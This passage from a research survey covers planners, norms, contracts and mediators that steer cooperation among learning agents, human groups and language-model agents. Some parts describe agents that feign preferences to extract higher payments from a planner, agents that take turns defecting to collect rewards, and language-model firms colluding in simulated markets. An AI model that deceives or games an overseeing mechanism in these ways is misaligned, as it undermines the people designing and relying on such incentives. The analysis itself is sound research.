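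Low adaptive regret is even less plausible. The gradient learner that needed 10,000 rounds to drift back from defection had no regret overall, but it had large regret over those last rounds. Contexts raise a similar problem. Yorulmaz and Başar assume that an agent keeps a separate record of what it has learned in each context and continues from that record, unchanged, when the context returns, but a neural network normally uses the same parameters everywhere, so what it learns in one test can affect its behaviour in the next.

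Even for agents that meet the assumptions, the bounds are of little use in large games. In extensive-form games, the bounds grow with the number of ways the game can unfold. In a 1,000-step game like Cleanup, a single agent with two actions per step could make the game unfold in about 10^301 ways. The planner also needs to know or compute a suitable equilibrium, which is hard in a game of that size.

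The payment rules may be more useful than the bounds. A planner could promise deep learners a reward for cooperating when others defect, then measure how much it ends up paying. The published tests with CFR+ give some reason to expect low payments in small games, but not in games where agents must discover cooperation through long exploration.

### Agents that act against the planner's learning rule

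An agent that thinks ahead may choose to incur regret. Suppose the planner in the 2025 learning algorithm wants an agent to play B, but the agent values A at 0.7 and B at 0.3. An honest agent reveals the gap of 0.4, and the planner then pays it about 0.4 per round to play B.

Now suppose the agent acts as if the gap were 0.8. It favours A until the payments reach 0.6 for A and 1.4 for B, and then plays each action half the time, which keeps them there. Including payments, it earns 1.3 from A and 1.7 from B, for an average of 1.5. An honest agent also earns 1.5 once its payments settle at 0.8 and 1.2. The deception therefore does not reduce the agent's earnings in the learning stage, and it doubles the later payment to 0.8. The agent's regret in the learning stage is 0.2 per round, because always playing B would have earned 1.7 at those payments. But if it had always played B, the planner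 would have lowered the payment for B.

Regret does not measure this effect because it is calculated with the planner's past offers held fixed. The theorems therefore protect the planner from agents that are slow or stubborn, but not from agents that adjust their behaviour to influence future offers. The same problem can arise when the agent itself is honest but its owner is not. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2022), Yoav Kolumbus and Noam Nisan find that people who let a no-regret algorithm play for them can gain by giving it false preferences. Such an algorithm would satisfy the planner's assumption while pursuing a goal that its owner chose to attract higher payments.

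One defence is for the planner to react slowly to what it learns. Nika Haghtalab and colleagues (2022) showed that this can work against an agent that values future rewards less than present ones, because the benefit of deceiving the planner then arrives too late to make up for the reward the agent gives up now. Reacting slowly also slows the planner's learning, and in the example above the agent gives up no reward by deceiving the planner.

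Agents may still collude when the planner knows all payoffs and never changes its rule, even though such a planner has no estimates to corrupt. If the planner promises 5 to a lone cooperator in the Stag Hunt, two agents can take turns defecting. Each earns 5 in one round and 2 in the next, an average of 3.5, so both do better than the 3 they get from mutual cooperation. They still have regret, since each could earn 3 instead of 2 by cooperating in the rounds when it defects.

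The proofs for games with several moves require the planner to promise much larger payments. With two agents and 100 million rounds, the planner in Yorulmaz and Başar's formula promises an obedient agent 160 times the largest payoff in the game whenever the other disobeys. Agents that took turns disobeying would each collect an average of 80 times that payoff per round. A lower cap on payments would reduce the temptation to do this, but when the planner sees only the agents' moves, no fixed cap is enough to guarantee steering in every game.

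## Institutions that emerge among the agents without a planner

A planner that pays for cooperation has to know what the agents want, and agents may mislead it to get larger payments. Human groups often manage without a planner. Drivers honk at a car that cuts in, and most learn not to cut in, although no official set the penalty. Researchers have built learning agents that enforce rules on one another in a similar way. Their designers still build in some parts, such as a motive to punish, so the institutions are only partly emergent.

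### Learning a norm from public sanctions

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, studied agents that can punish each other with a short-range beam. One hit freezes the target for 25 steps. If a second hit follows soon afterwards, the target loses 10 points and is removed for another 25 steps. Whenever one agent has another in range, the whole group receives a record of what the first agent saw and whether it fired, but each agent's rewards and policy stay private.

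Each agent is an ordinary reinforcement learner with two additions:

- A classifier Ψ takes the view *o* that an agent had just before it could fire, and estimates the probability that it fired. Training minimises the average of −z log Ψ(o) − (1 − z) log(1 − Ψ(o)), where *z* is 1 if the agent fired and 0 if it did not.
- A motive to punish as the group does gives an agent a bonus α for firing when its classifier's estimate is at least one half, and a penalty β for firing when the estimate is lower.

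The designers thus make agents want to agree about punishment, but leave open what they punish.

In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents share a field with 384 sites that grow red, green or blue berries. Berries of one colour grow faster when more sites have that colour, so the group needs to agree on one colour. Half the agents earn 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, and the other half have the same preference for green. Agents can replant sites in a new colour, but this takes time away from eating, so each would rather leave the work to others. An agent takes on the colour it last planted and may turn grey when it eats, which makes free riders easy to spot.

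Over 20 runs, groups with the classifier devoted more of the field to one colour than ordinary learners did, and they earned more even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment. They fired about as often as ordinary learners, so the gain came from a change in which agents they hit. The method also raised returns in a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution, where agents have to concentrate on cleaning the same kind.

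Groups in the Cleanup game did better when agents learned from public records of sanctions than when they learned only from punishments they saw themselves, though even the latter groups did better than ordinary learners. Vinitsky and colleagues also had to stop training the classifier partway through, because otherwise returns rose early and then fell. This is possibly because once agents stop committing an offence, the classifier gets no new examples of it and stops predicting that the group punishes it. The harvesters in LIO may have begun to reward missed cleaning shots for a similar reason.

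### How a bad norm takes hold

The classifier amplifies whatever pattern of punishment appears early in training. No agent in Allelopathic Harvest likes blue berries best, but some groups settled on a mostly blue field. If agents happen to plant blue at first and punish those that don't, their classifiers learn this pattern and the motive to agree reinforces it.

The growth rule shows why such a norm can survive. A field with one colour grows three times as many berries as a field divided equally among three. If the agents eat everything and share each colour evenly, an average berry is worth 1.5 points in an all-red field, 1 in an all-blue field and 1.33 in the mixed field. Total rewards for the red, blue and mixed fields are then in the ratio 4.5 to 3 to 1.33. The group more than doubles its reward by moving from the mixed field to blue, although it would earn 50% more with red than with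 blue.

Moving from blue to red is harder. A red site grows berries in proportion to the number of red sites, so even for an agent that prefers red, it is worth more than a blue site only when over a third of the field is red. The first agents to replant would lose berries, and the others would punish them for replanting.

The norm also depends on what the agents can see. In nearly uniform fields, hard-working agents had little left to replant, so they turned grey when they ate and looked like free riders. They learned to recolour berries just to avoid punishment. Vinitsky and colleagues fixed this by making an agent's colour last longer as the field became more uniform.

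### Why a pointless rule can help

Some human norms forbid things that harm nobody, such as wearing the wrong colour to a funeral. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) calls these "silly rules" and shows in a formal model that groups with more of them achieve higher payoffs if following the rules does not itself lower payoffs. Silly rules give members more chances to see whether their group enforces its rules, which helps them decide whether to stay.

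Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, tested whether such rules also help agents learn. Eight agents at a time, drawn from a population of 12, forage among 24 types of berry. A berry is normally worth 4 points, but one type is poisonous, and 100 steps after eating it an agent starts to get only 1 point per berry. The delay makes it very hard to learn which berry was responsible.

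Agents can punish each other with a beam. The agent that fires it loses 20 points and the target loses 35. The researchers compared populations with no taboo, with a taboo on the poisonous berry, and with taboos on both the poisonous berry and a harmless one. When an agent eats a taboo berry, the others see it change colour. The next agent to hit it with the beam receives 35 points, for a net gain of 15, and the colour change disappears.

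Populations without a taboo never learned to avoid the poison. Those with one taboo did better, and those with two did better still. In the third and fourth tenths of training, the second taboo, a silly rule, also raised the group's total reward (p = 0.0005 and p = 0.003), despite the additional punishment it caused. By the end of training, only the advantage in avoiding poison remained.

The order in which agents learn helps to explain the result. They first stop hitting unmarked agents, then get better at hitting marked ones, and only then start to avoid taboo berries, because compliance doesn't increase an agent's reward until others punish reliably. According to an abstract published by SIOE (2021), a society for institutional economics, a later version of the study confirmed that learning to comply builds on having learned to enforce.

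Silly rules provide more practice at enforcement. An agent that eats at random breaks a taboo about once every 24 berries under one rule and once every 12 under two. Agents need this practice because careless punishment is expensive. If a fraction *q* of an agent's hits land on marked agents, its average gain per hit is

15q − 20(1 − q) = 35q − 20,

which is positive only if *q* is above 57%. Mistakes are also worse for the group, which loses 55 points when an agent hits an unmarked target and 20 when it hits a marked one. Some populations with only the useful taboo fell back into indiscriminate punishment. Those with both taboos did not.

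The benefit tended to be larger when there were more agents, more types of berry or a longer delay before the poison took effect, but it did not rise steadily with any of these. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that their environment supplied the rules, so the agents only had to learn to enforce and follow them. They compare this to medieval Iceland, where an official called the lawspeaker declared the law and private individuals enforced it.

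### Following a public authority

The lawspeaker is what Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast call a classification institution, a public source of rulings on which behaviour counts as punishable. Such an institution can also be a chief, a council of elders or a court. Its function is to get ordinary members of the group to punish the same things. It needs no police, because those members do the punishing themselves.

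Suppose two customers suspect a trader of giving short measure. Each customer who boycotts the trader loses 1 in trade. If both boycott, the trader stops, which is worth 3 to each, but a boycott by one customer achieves nothing. Boycotting is worthwhile only for a customer who thinks the probability that the other will join is above one third. The customers may disagree about what counts as short measure, so neither can be sure the other will join.

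Now suppose an elder rules publicly on each case, and each customer expects the other to follow the ruling. After a ruling against the trader, a customer earns 2 by joining the boycott and 0 by staying out. Without such a ruling, a customer who boycotts alone loses 1. Each customer therefore does best by following the elder, as long as the other does too. The same holds for a different definition of short measure, provided stopping the practice is still worth more than 1 to each customer, so an institution can be stable even if its rule is not the best one.

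*Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a correlated equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by using its own classification if everyone else uses the institution's. A newcomer still has to find out which institution the group follows, so the paper gives a language-model agent a module that checks, for each possible action, whether the community would criticise it and whether each institution would. An institution loses weight each time its classification doesn't match the community's criticism. If each mistake halved the weight, for instance, three mistakes would leave an institution with an eighth of its original weight.

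The agent was told only to "be a good citizen" in a simulated village with up to five crops. Chieftains announce which crop to harvest, and villagers with hard-coded behaviour criticise anyone who departs from the local custom. In one experiment, the villagers ignored the only chieftain. With five villagers, the agent with the module almost stopped harvesting the chieftain's crop, while an agent without the module continued to harvest it often. With only one villager to learn from, the module did not prevent the agent from harvesting that crop. In another experiment, the villagers followed one of several chieftains, and the agent with the module chose the right crop at least 90% of the time in every setting.

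Each setting had only three trials, and the villagers' loyalties never changed. The results show that an agent can join an existing institution, but not that a group of such agents would settle on an authority by themselves.

Newer models still have trouble inferring rules that no institution announces. In *NormGym* (2026), which tests how well models infer norms from social interaction, 43% of the rules that Claude Opus 5 came to believe were spurious and another 29% were generic to the task. GPT-5.6 Sol produced fewer rules, of which 34% were correct or partly correct. Agents that enforced mistaken beliefs like these would create silly rules by accident. Such rules might not have the benefits seen in the foraging game, where every agent could see who had broken a rule.

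### Contracts that agents sign

Agents can also agree on reward transfers before they play. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), one agent proposes a contract that transfers reward between agents depending on what they do. Any agent can veto it. If all accept, the environment makes the transfers automatically, but the agents remain free to choose any action.

Their example uses the Prisoner's Dilemma from the LOLA experiments, where a lone defector gets 0 and its victim gets −3. Under the contract, a defector pays the other agent 1.5. A lone defector and its victim then both end up with −1.5, so cooperating is better by 0.5 whatever the other agent does. Both agents sign because they expect −1 each from mutual cooperation with the contract and −2 each from mutual defection without it. A revenue-neutral planner could impose the same transfer, but here the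 agents choose it. The contract must be binding, because an agent that has already benefited from the other's cooperation has no selfish reason to pay for it.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that with a rich enough choice of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises total welfare. (In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no agent relies on a threat that it would not carry out.) However, the proposer takes the entire gain. In the example, it can add a signing fee of 1, which leaves the other agent with −2, the same as if it had refused, and the proposer with 0. Letting several agents propose contracts doesn't solve this, because the welfare guarantee then fails. An agent may use its own contract to strengthen its position to refuse the next one.

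For larger games, the researchers let agents practise under random contracts for the first nine tenths of training. The agents then kept that behaviour while they learned which contracts to propose and accept. In Cleanup and Harvest with up to eight agents, this method matched or beat a central controller, except in two-agent Harvest, where there was hardly a dilemma. The researchers chose the form of the contract for each game, so in Cleanup, for example, the agents could decide only how much to pay for each piece of waste removed.

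### Mediators that agents choose to accept

A mediator plays on behalf of the agents that hand over control to it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it can cooperate if both agents join and defect if only one does. An agent then never loses by joining and gains if the other joins too.

With three or more agents, outsiders can exploit a mediator's members. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) describes a game in which each of three agents can contribute 1 to a common pot, which is doubled and divided equally. If all three contribute, each gains 1. Suppose the mediator contributes for its members whenever at least two have joined. If two join, each gains 1/3, while the third agent gains 4/3 by contributing nothing, so it stays out.

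The mediator can prevent this by making two members contribute only 75% of the time. The outsider's gain falls to 0.75 × 4/3 = 1, so it no longer does better by staying out. The two members would average just 0.25 each, but only if the third agent refuses to join.

Ivanov and colleagues trained a mediator to find such policies. When it acts for agent *i*, it maximises

Σ rⱼ (members) + λᵢrᵢ − Σ λⱼrⱼ (outsiders).

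The weight λᵢ rises if agent *i* would do better by leaving, and an outsider's weight rises if that agent does better by staying out. With three agents, the mediator learned to contribute 77% of the time when two had joined, close to the ideal 75%. The table gives average reward on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Agents | No mediator | Mediator that maximises members' welfare only | Mediator with the added weights |
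|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 25 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.82 |

The need for consent also protects agents from a planner that maximises only total welfare. In another game, each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but the total is highest, at 5, when the second agent gives up its whole payoff. A mediator that maximised only total welfare chose this sacrifice, so the second agent refused to join and both agents defected. With the added weights, the mediator mixed sacrifice with mutual cooperation. Both agents nearly always joined, and total welfare was about 4.35, close to the maximum of 4.5 possible when the second agent must get at least 1.

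Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, let language models write the contracts and mediators themselves. The six models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and the older GPT-4o, all told to maximise their own points. In each of four social dilemmas, every agent proposed an arrangement, the group voted, and the agents played under the winning one. On a scale where universal defection scores 0% and universal cooperation 100%, the average payoff was 7% with no arrangement, 70% with mediators and 80% with contracts. It was 59% when agents repeated the game with the same partner, and 23% to 32% when they met new partners and had information about those partners' past behaviour.

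When simulated users switched to whichever model earned the most, contracts and mediators brought payoffs to almost 100%, while payoffs without any arrangement fell to 2%. But the gains from contracts were uneven in the original mix of models, where one version of Gemini 3 Flash averaged 114% of the payoff from universal cooperation and GPT-4o averaged 45%. The option to make agreements also doesn't guarantee cooperation, because it's still an equilibrium for every agent to reject all contracts and defect.

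### Comparison with a central planner

These arrangements move some of the planner's work to the agents, but each still relies on something from the designer.

| Arrangement | Information needed | Who picks the outcome | What the designer supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner that pays incentives | Usually the agents' rewards, sometimes their learning rules | The planner | A goal and the payments |
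| Norm learned from sanctions | A record of punishments and their context | Nobody; early chance events matter | The motive to punish as others do |
| Classification institution | Its rulings, and whether others follow them | The institution, if the group accepts it | In the village experiment, a group that already follows one |
| Contract | Actions or their results | The proposer, subject to a veto | The types of contract and their enforcement |
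| Mediator | Members' observations, and all agents' rewards in training | The mediator, subject to consent | A welfare goal and control of members' actions |

Norms learned from sanctions rely least on private information. This makes them attractive for groups that include people or competing companies' software, whose rewards a planner can't observe.

Shared enforcement should also be more robust to the loss of one enforcer. Baumann's agents returned to defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma when their only planner was switched off, whereas a group of 16 agents that punish each other still has 15 enforcers if one leaves. But all 16 depend on the same built-in motive. In the foraging game, the environment gives an agent 35 points for hitting a rule-breaker. Without that reward, the agent would lose 20 points per hit and gain nothing, so selfish agents would have no reason to keep punishing.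 Contracts have a similar weakness, since a defector gains by withholding the agreed transfer if nobody enforces it. None of the punishment or contract studies removed these supports after cooperation had formed, so they don't show how long cooperation would last without them.

Agents can escape harmful norms most easily under contracts, because they can reject the next proposal. A group stuck with blue berries gets no similar chance to reconsider, and its classifiers measure only what the group punishes, not how well the group is doing. A planner that measures welfare could detect the problem and reward agents for replanting, but a planner with a bad goal could impose a bad norm on everyone.

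A planner would probably need to intervene less if it acted before the norm forms. Because the classifiers amplify early patterns, a short subsidy for planting red at the start of training might be enough to steer the agents to a better norm, which they would then enforce themselves. Vinitsky and colleagues did not test such a subsidy.

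## Planners for people and for language-model agents

Researchers can train a new group of reinforcement-learning agents each time they test whether a short subsidy leads to a better norm. They can't retrain people from scratch, and few can retrain a commercial language model, so a planner for either has to work with existing habits. Most studies prepare the planner on stand-ins, either small networks that imitate people or language models that simulate workers. The results therefore depend on how realistically the stand-ins adapt.

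### A redistribution rule that people vote for

*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) uses the same shared pot as *The Good Shepherd*, with four players, ten rounds and a fund that grows by a factor of 1.6. One "head" player receives 10 coins per round. The three "tail" players all receive the same amount, between 2 and 10 coins.

The planner's goal is to win votes. Each group plays ten rounds under each of two planners and then votes on which one to play under again, for more money. A planner with three of the four votes has a 75% chance of running the extra rounds, so nobody gains by voting against their real preference.

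Koster and colleagues compared the planner with three simple rules:

- *strict egalitarian*, which gives everybody an equal share,
- *libertarian*, which returns 1.6 coins for every coin a player contributed,
- *liberal egalitarian*, which divides the fund in proportion to the fraction of their coins that players contributed.

Suppose the head player contributes 5 of its 10 coins, and each tail player contributes all 4 of its own. The fund grows to 27.2 coins. Strict egalitarian division gives each player 6.8. The libertarian rule gives the head player 8 and each tail player 6.4. The liberal egalitarian rule gives the head player 3.9 and each tail player 7.8, so the head player gets back less than it contributed. In an experiment on the three rules, tail players learned to contribute more under the liberal egalitarian rule, but head players did not.

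The method for finding a better rule has four steps:

1. Record people playing under various rules. The training data came from about 4,000 people.
2. Train a neural network to predict each player's next contribution from the game so far.
3. Train the planner on groups of these imitation players, to maximise the votes it would get from them.
4. Test the planner on new people, add their games to the data and repeat.

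The imitation players need a rule for voting as well. In pilot games, people's votes depended most on their payouts relative to the coins they had received. If *y* is a player's payout divided by its endowment, added up over the ten rounds, the probability of a vote for planner A over planner B is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4(y_A − y_B))).

The resulting planner mostly followed the liberal egalitarian rule but paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. The table shows how people voted.

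| Rival | Voters | Share of votes for the learned planner |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 776 | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 740 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1,744 | 54.5% |
| Planner trained on simulated selfish players | 736 | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 244 | 63.3% |

The referees were former players who had practised for about an hour and earned £2 per vote. They gave too little credit to tail players who contributed most of their small endowments.

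The planner's win over the liberal egalitarian rule depended on the endowments. The planner won 64.5% of the votes when all players received 10 coins. When the tail players received 2 or 4 coins, it won 47.4%, which is not reliably different from a tie.

### How well imitation captures learning

The planner trained on selfish players used no human data. Its simulated players followed the gradient of their own income. When endowments were unequal, it learned to pay mainly the three tail players, who held most of the votes. Human head players soon stopped contributing, which left less money for everyone, including the tail players. When endowments were equal, this planner was about as popular as the one based on human data. Selfish learners were therefore an adequate substitute for people only when everyone started with the same amount.

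The imitation networks' parameters are frozen while the planner trains, but the networks remember the game so far and can respond to it. If people in the data contribute more after a few rounds with high payoffs, the imitation players do too. They can therefore reproduce how people learn within a ten-round game, but the data contain no examples of what people would learn over fifty games or after talking with other groups.

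A new planner may also treat the imitation players in ways that nobody in the data experienced. Tacchetti and colleagues, several of whom worked on these studies, call this a paradox because training a good planner requires a good model of people, but training that model requires data on how people respond to the planner. They warn that imitation can work poorly outside its training data. It can also miss sudden changes in a whole group's behaviour, as when so many people have telephones that everyone else wants one. OBOE had a similar problem with free-standing walls in Harvest.

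One solution is to move away from the data in small steps. *HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) started with a randomly initialised planner and ran seven cycles of collecting data, updating the imitation players and improving the planner. This took 1,656 people and cost about $40,000. In each cycle, people played two games under the same planner and voted for the one they preferred. The games differed only because people played them differently, but the votes still showed what kinds of outcome people liked.

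The researchers limited the planner to 2,000 training updates in every cycle except the last, which had a limit of 10,000. More updates per cycle would have reduced the number of cycles, but the imitation players would have had to extrapolate further. People preferred the final planner to a strong rival that it had never trained against.

### Keeping a common pool alive

The fund in these games starts afresh each round, so a bad round does no lasting damage. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) studied a pool that can run out. It starts at its maximum of 200 units. In each of 40 rounds, the planner allocates units to four players, who each decide how much to return and keep the rest. Returned units grow by 40%. The pool lasts if players keep at most about 29% (1 − 1/1.4) of what they receive, but each player earns more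 in the current round by keeping everything.

The simplest rules divide the pool equally or in proportion to what each player returned in the last round. Equal division encourages free riding, and only 5% of groups still had a pool after 40 rounds. Proportional division kept the pool going in 60% of groups, but never with all four players still taking part. A player who returns nothing gets nothing in the next round, and so can never return anything again.

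The researchers trained imitation players on 537 games, then trained a planner to maximise the total amount that players kept. They tested each rule with 40 groups of real people. Under the planner, players kept about 150% more in total than under the proportional rule, and the Gini index was just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4. The pool lasted in 65% of the planner's groups, and in more than half of those all four players were still active.

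The planner divided the pool more equally when it was full. When the pool was low, the planner favoured players who returned a lot. It often cut off players who returned little, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer to bring them back.

Koster and colleagues turned the first part of this strategy into a formula. If R is the size of the pool, the planner divides a fraction

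w = (R/200)²²

of it equally and the rest in proportion to past returns. With 190 units in the pool, it divides 32% equally. With 180 it divides 10% equally, and with 150 almost nothing. In a new experiment, players kept about as much under this formula as under the learned planner, and the outcome was more equal.

The imitation players had predicted this result without any data on the formula, which is good evidence that they can extrapolate. However, the formula only mixes two rules already in their data, and 234 of their training games used early versions of the learned planner. The researchers also selected the imitation networks partly by how much they earned in simulated games.

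A later experiment tested learning over a longer period by having groups play three games in a row, averaging about 27 rounds each. The amount players kept rose from the first game to the third under a retrained version of the planner. It fell under the proportional rule, even though the instructions explained that keeping 29% was sustainable. The planner thus became more effective as players gained experience, at least over about 80 rounds.

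### Changing who interacts with whom

A planner can also influence people without changing their payoffs. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) placed groups of 16 people in a network. In each of 15 rounds, a player who cooperated paid 0.05 for each neighbour, and each neighbour received 0.1. The planner then recommended making or breaking links, and the players decided whether to accept.

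Cooperation began at an average of 69.5%. The table shows where it ended.

| Planner | Groups | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| No changes to the network | 11 | 42.8% |
| Random recommendations | 13 | 57.0% |
| Separate defectors from cooperators | 11 | 61.2% |
| Learned planner | 13 | 77.7% |

The learned planner disconnected defectors from one another but did not isolate them. It placed them in small neighbourhoods made up almost entirely of cooperators. Early in the game it created many links between cooperators and defectors, and later it recommended breaking more of them. A simple rule based on this pattern worked about as well in 14 more groups. Cooperation fell under two other planners, which made the network about as dense or denser but ignored who was cooperating.

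Defectors under the learned planner earned at least as much as cooperators on average, so money alone gave them little reason to change. McKee and colleagues suggest that a sense of fairness and a tendency to conform also mattered. A planner trained on purely selfish learners might never have found this strategy, because those learners would probably have kept defecting. The simulated players in this study instead followed a formula fitted to human data, in which the chance of cooperating depended on the number and share of cooperating neighbours.

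*Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) reports an earlier experiment with 1,024 people, in which bots used only local information to intervene in people's choice of partners. Cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4%. McKee and colleagues based their strategy of separating defectors on this work, but cooperation declined when they used it in their own game. A strategy that works on people in one game may therefore fail in a similar-looking one.

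Gentle interventions may also wear off. Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025), in *From self-interest to collective action*, gave people a default amount to take from a common resource. People took less with a low default and more with a high one, but in both cases they gradually returned to the level of a group without a default. The low default lost its effect sooner.

### Tax planners made of language models

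Language models make stand-ins for people easier to create, because a researcher can describe a person in a prompt instead of collecting data. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) built an economy of 100 workers from Llama 3.1, an open model with eight billion parameters. Each worker has a written biography. One, for example, is a start-up founder who sees high taxes as a punishment for success. The workers' skills are based on US income data. At each step, a worker reads a summary of its recent income, taxes and utility, then chooses how many hours to work per week.

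The same model also acts as the planner. At the start of each tax year, it receives summaries of incomes and utilities and a list of the best tax schedules so far. It can then change each marginal tax rate by up to 20 percentage points. Its objective is to maximize the sum of the workers' utilities, each divided by that worker's income.

Karten and colleagues varied the length of the tax year to find out how much time workers need to adapt.

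| Steps per tax year | Total steps | Welfare, as a share of the estimated best |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 310 | 62.3% |
| 16 | 600 | 64.9% |
| 64 | 2,000 | 84.9% |
| 128 | 6,000 | 90.0% |
| 256 | 6,000 | 90.0% |

Scores were low in short years probably because the planner judged each tax schedule before workers had responded to it. After a tax change, the workers' utility took about 120 steps to stop improving. The low scores did not come from too few revisions, since the planner had about 39 chances to revise taxes in the first row and only 23 in the last.

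With seven tax brackets, the planner's schedule produced 93% more welfare than the US federal schedule, but a schedule that the researchers found by testing variations on the planner's produced 114% more. With three brackets and purely rational utilities, the Saez formula also beat the planner, although the paper's abstract describes the planner as improving on Saez solutions. Both schedules that beat the planner's had the advantage of starting from its solution.

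*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang et al., 2025) uses a version of the language model Qwen for both the government and 50 households. Households decide how much to work and spend, and review their past decisions every three months. The government revises tax rates to raise equality times productivity. Over the first 40 of 120 months, the government's taxes did about as well as the US tax and the Saez formula. They then did better than both, with unemployment between 2% and 5% and inflation of about 8%, though inflation was lower under the Saez formula.

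The economy without taxes had the lowest productivity, which Wang and colleagues measure as average wealth. They consider this realistic, but the opposite happened in Gather-Trade-Build, where higher taxes reduced production. The difference could come from the simulated economy or from how the language model portrays households. Without data on how real households respond to the same taxes, the planner's lead is hard to interpret.

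### Is adaptation in context a kind of learning?

In both tax studies, the language models' parameters θ never change. A worker's action depends on θ and on the text *h* it has read so far:

action = π(θ, h).

The policy is frozen, and behaviour changes only because *h* grows. The imitation players and the sequence models of Weis and colleagues adapt in the same way, but the models in ShapeLLM updated their parameters after play.

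This makes some planning methods unusable. MetaGrad, for example, differentiates through changes in the agents' parameters, but these agents' parameters don't change. The planner has to try an intervention and observe the response. This is easier than with other learners, because erasing the text returns an agent to its starting point, and the planner can test interventions on any number of identical copies. The planner can't do this with people, or with agents that have permanent memories.

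It is less clear that the adaptation follows reward. A gradient learner moves towards higher reward by construction, whereas a language model may follow its biography, its instructions or habits from its original training. In *LLM Economist*, the prompts also supply some of what the workers would otherwise have to learn. In one example, the surrounding program determines that a worker lowered its utility by reducing its hours and therefore needs to work more. The prompt includes this conclusion, so the model only has to comply.

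The guarantees for no-regret agents may therefore not hold for language models. Researchers could check whether a worker's average regret, relative to the best fixed number of hours, shrinks over time. If it doesn't, the guarantees don't apply, even if the worker's behaviour settles quickly.

### The same models under different rules

A planner also needs to know whether a rule that works with one language model will work with another. Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, tested five sets of market rules on four models. Each market has four buyers, who value a good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers, whose costs are 30, 45, 65 and 85. These values and the instructions about payoffs stay the same, and only the trading rules change:

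- In a call market, everyone submits a price in secret and a program matches buyers with sellers.
- In a posted-offer market, sellers set prices and buyers choose among them. A posted-bid market reverses the roles.
- In a continuous double auction, traders arrive one at a time and can accept an existing offer or make a new one.
- In bilateral bargaining, random pairs each make one proposal, and trade if the two are compatible.

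The best possible outcome is three trades with a combined gain of 120. Every combination of model and rules had ten markets of five periods each. The table shows the percentage of the possible gain that traders achieved.

| Rules | Average | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 88.6 | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 |
| Continuous double auction | 71.5 | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 |
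| Posted offer | 66.5 | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 |
| Posted bid | 66.2 | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 |
| Bilateral bargaining | 56.4 | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 |

The rules also determined which side benefited more. Buyers received 83.7% of the gains when sellers posted prices and 14.3% when buyers posted them. The side that set prices apparently made overly generous offers.

On average, the best rules achieved 32 points more than the worst. But in the continuous double auction, the gap between the best and worst models was 54 points. Claude Sonnet did 18 points better in the continuous double auction than in the call market, but a planner that tested the rules only on the other three models would choose the call market. All four models date from 2025, so newer ones may trade differently. The markets were also too short to show whether experience would reduce the differences.

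Writing a rule into a prompt may not be enough to make models follow it. *Institutional AI* (2026) studies markets where firms run by language models can collude by restricting output. It compares markets with no governance, with a constitution in the prompt, and with public rules that the system enforces. According to *A Society of Researchers* (2026), enforced governance in simulated markets reduced severe collusion from 50% of runs to 5.6%, while a constitution in the prompt made no reliable difference. This fits the evidence from contracts, which changed the agents' behaviour because the environment carried out the transfers.

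Language models that can write enforceable rules may not adopt good ones. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents managed a fishery, wrote laws as short programs and voted on them. The laws could impose penalties, transfer resources or expel a member. When the fishery could no longer support everyone, the agents wrote laws that would have saved the group and then voted them down.

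A more capable model might solve some of these problems without new rules. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) notes that outcomes collapse with weaker models in GovSim, the fishing simulation on which the voting experiment builds. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) therefore compares the benefit of changing a group's rules with that of using a stronger model. A planner for language models needs this comparison because a rule that compensates for one model's weakness may be useless when a newer model replaces it.

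### Who chooses the planner's goal

Even a perfect model of the agents would not determine what the planner should aim for. In an example with invented numbers, a planner can choose among four ways to divide income between one head player and three tail players. Equality is measured as in Gather-Trade-Build.

| Plan | Head player | Each tail player | Total | Equality | Equality × total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
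| A | 20 | 6 | 38 | 0.63 | 24 |
| B | 10 | 8 | 34 | 0.94 | 32 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 28 | 1.00 | 28 |
| D | 0 | 9 | 27 | 0.67 | 18 |

A planner that maximises total income chooses A, one that maximises equality chooses C, and one that maximises the product of the two, the goal in *TaxAgent*, chooses B. If players vote for whichever option gives them more income, D beats each of the others by three votes to one, although it has the lowest total income and leaves the head player with nothing.

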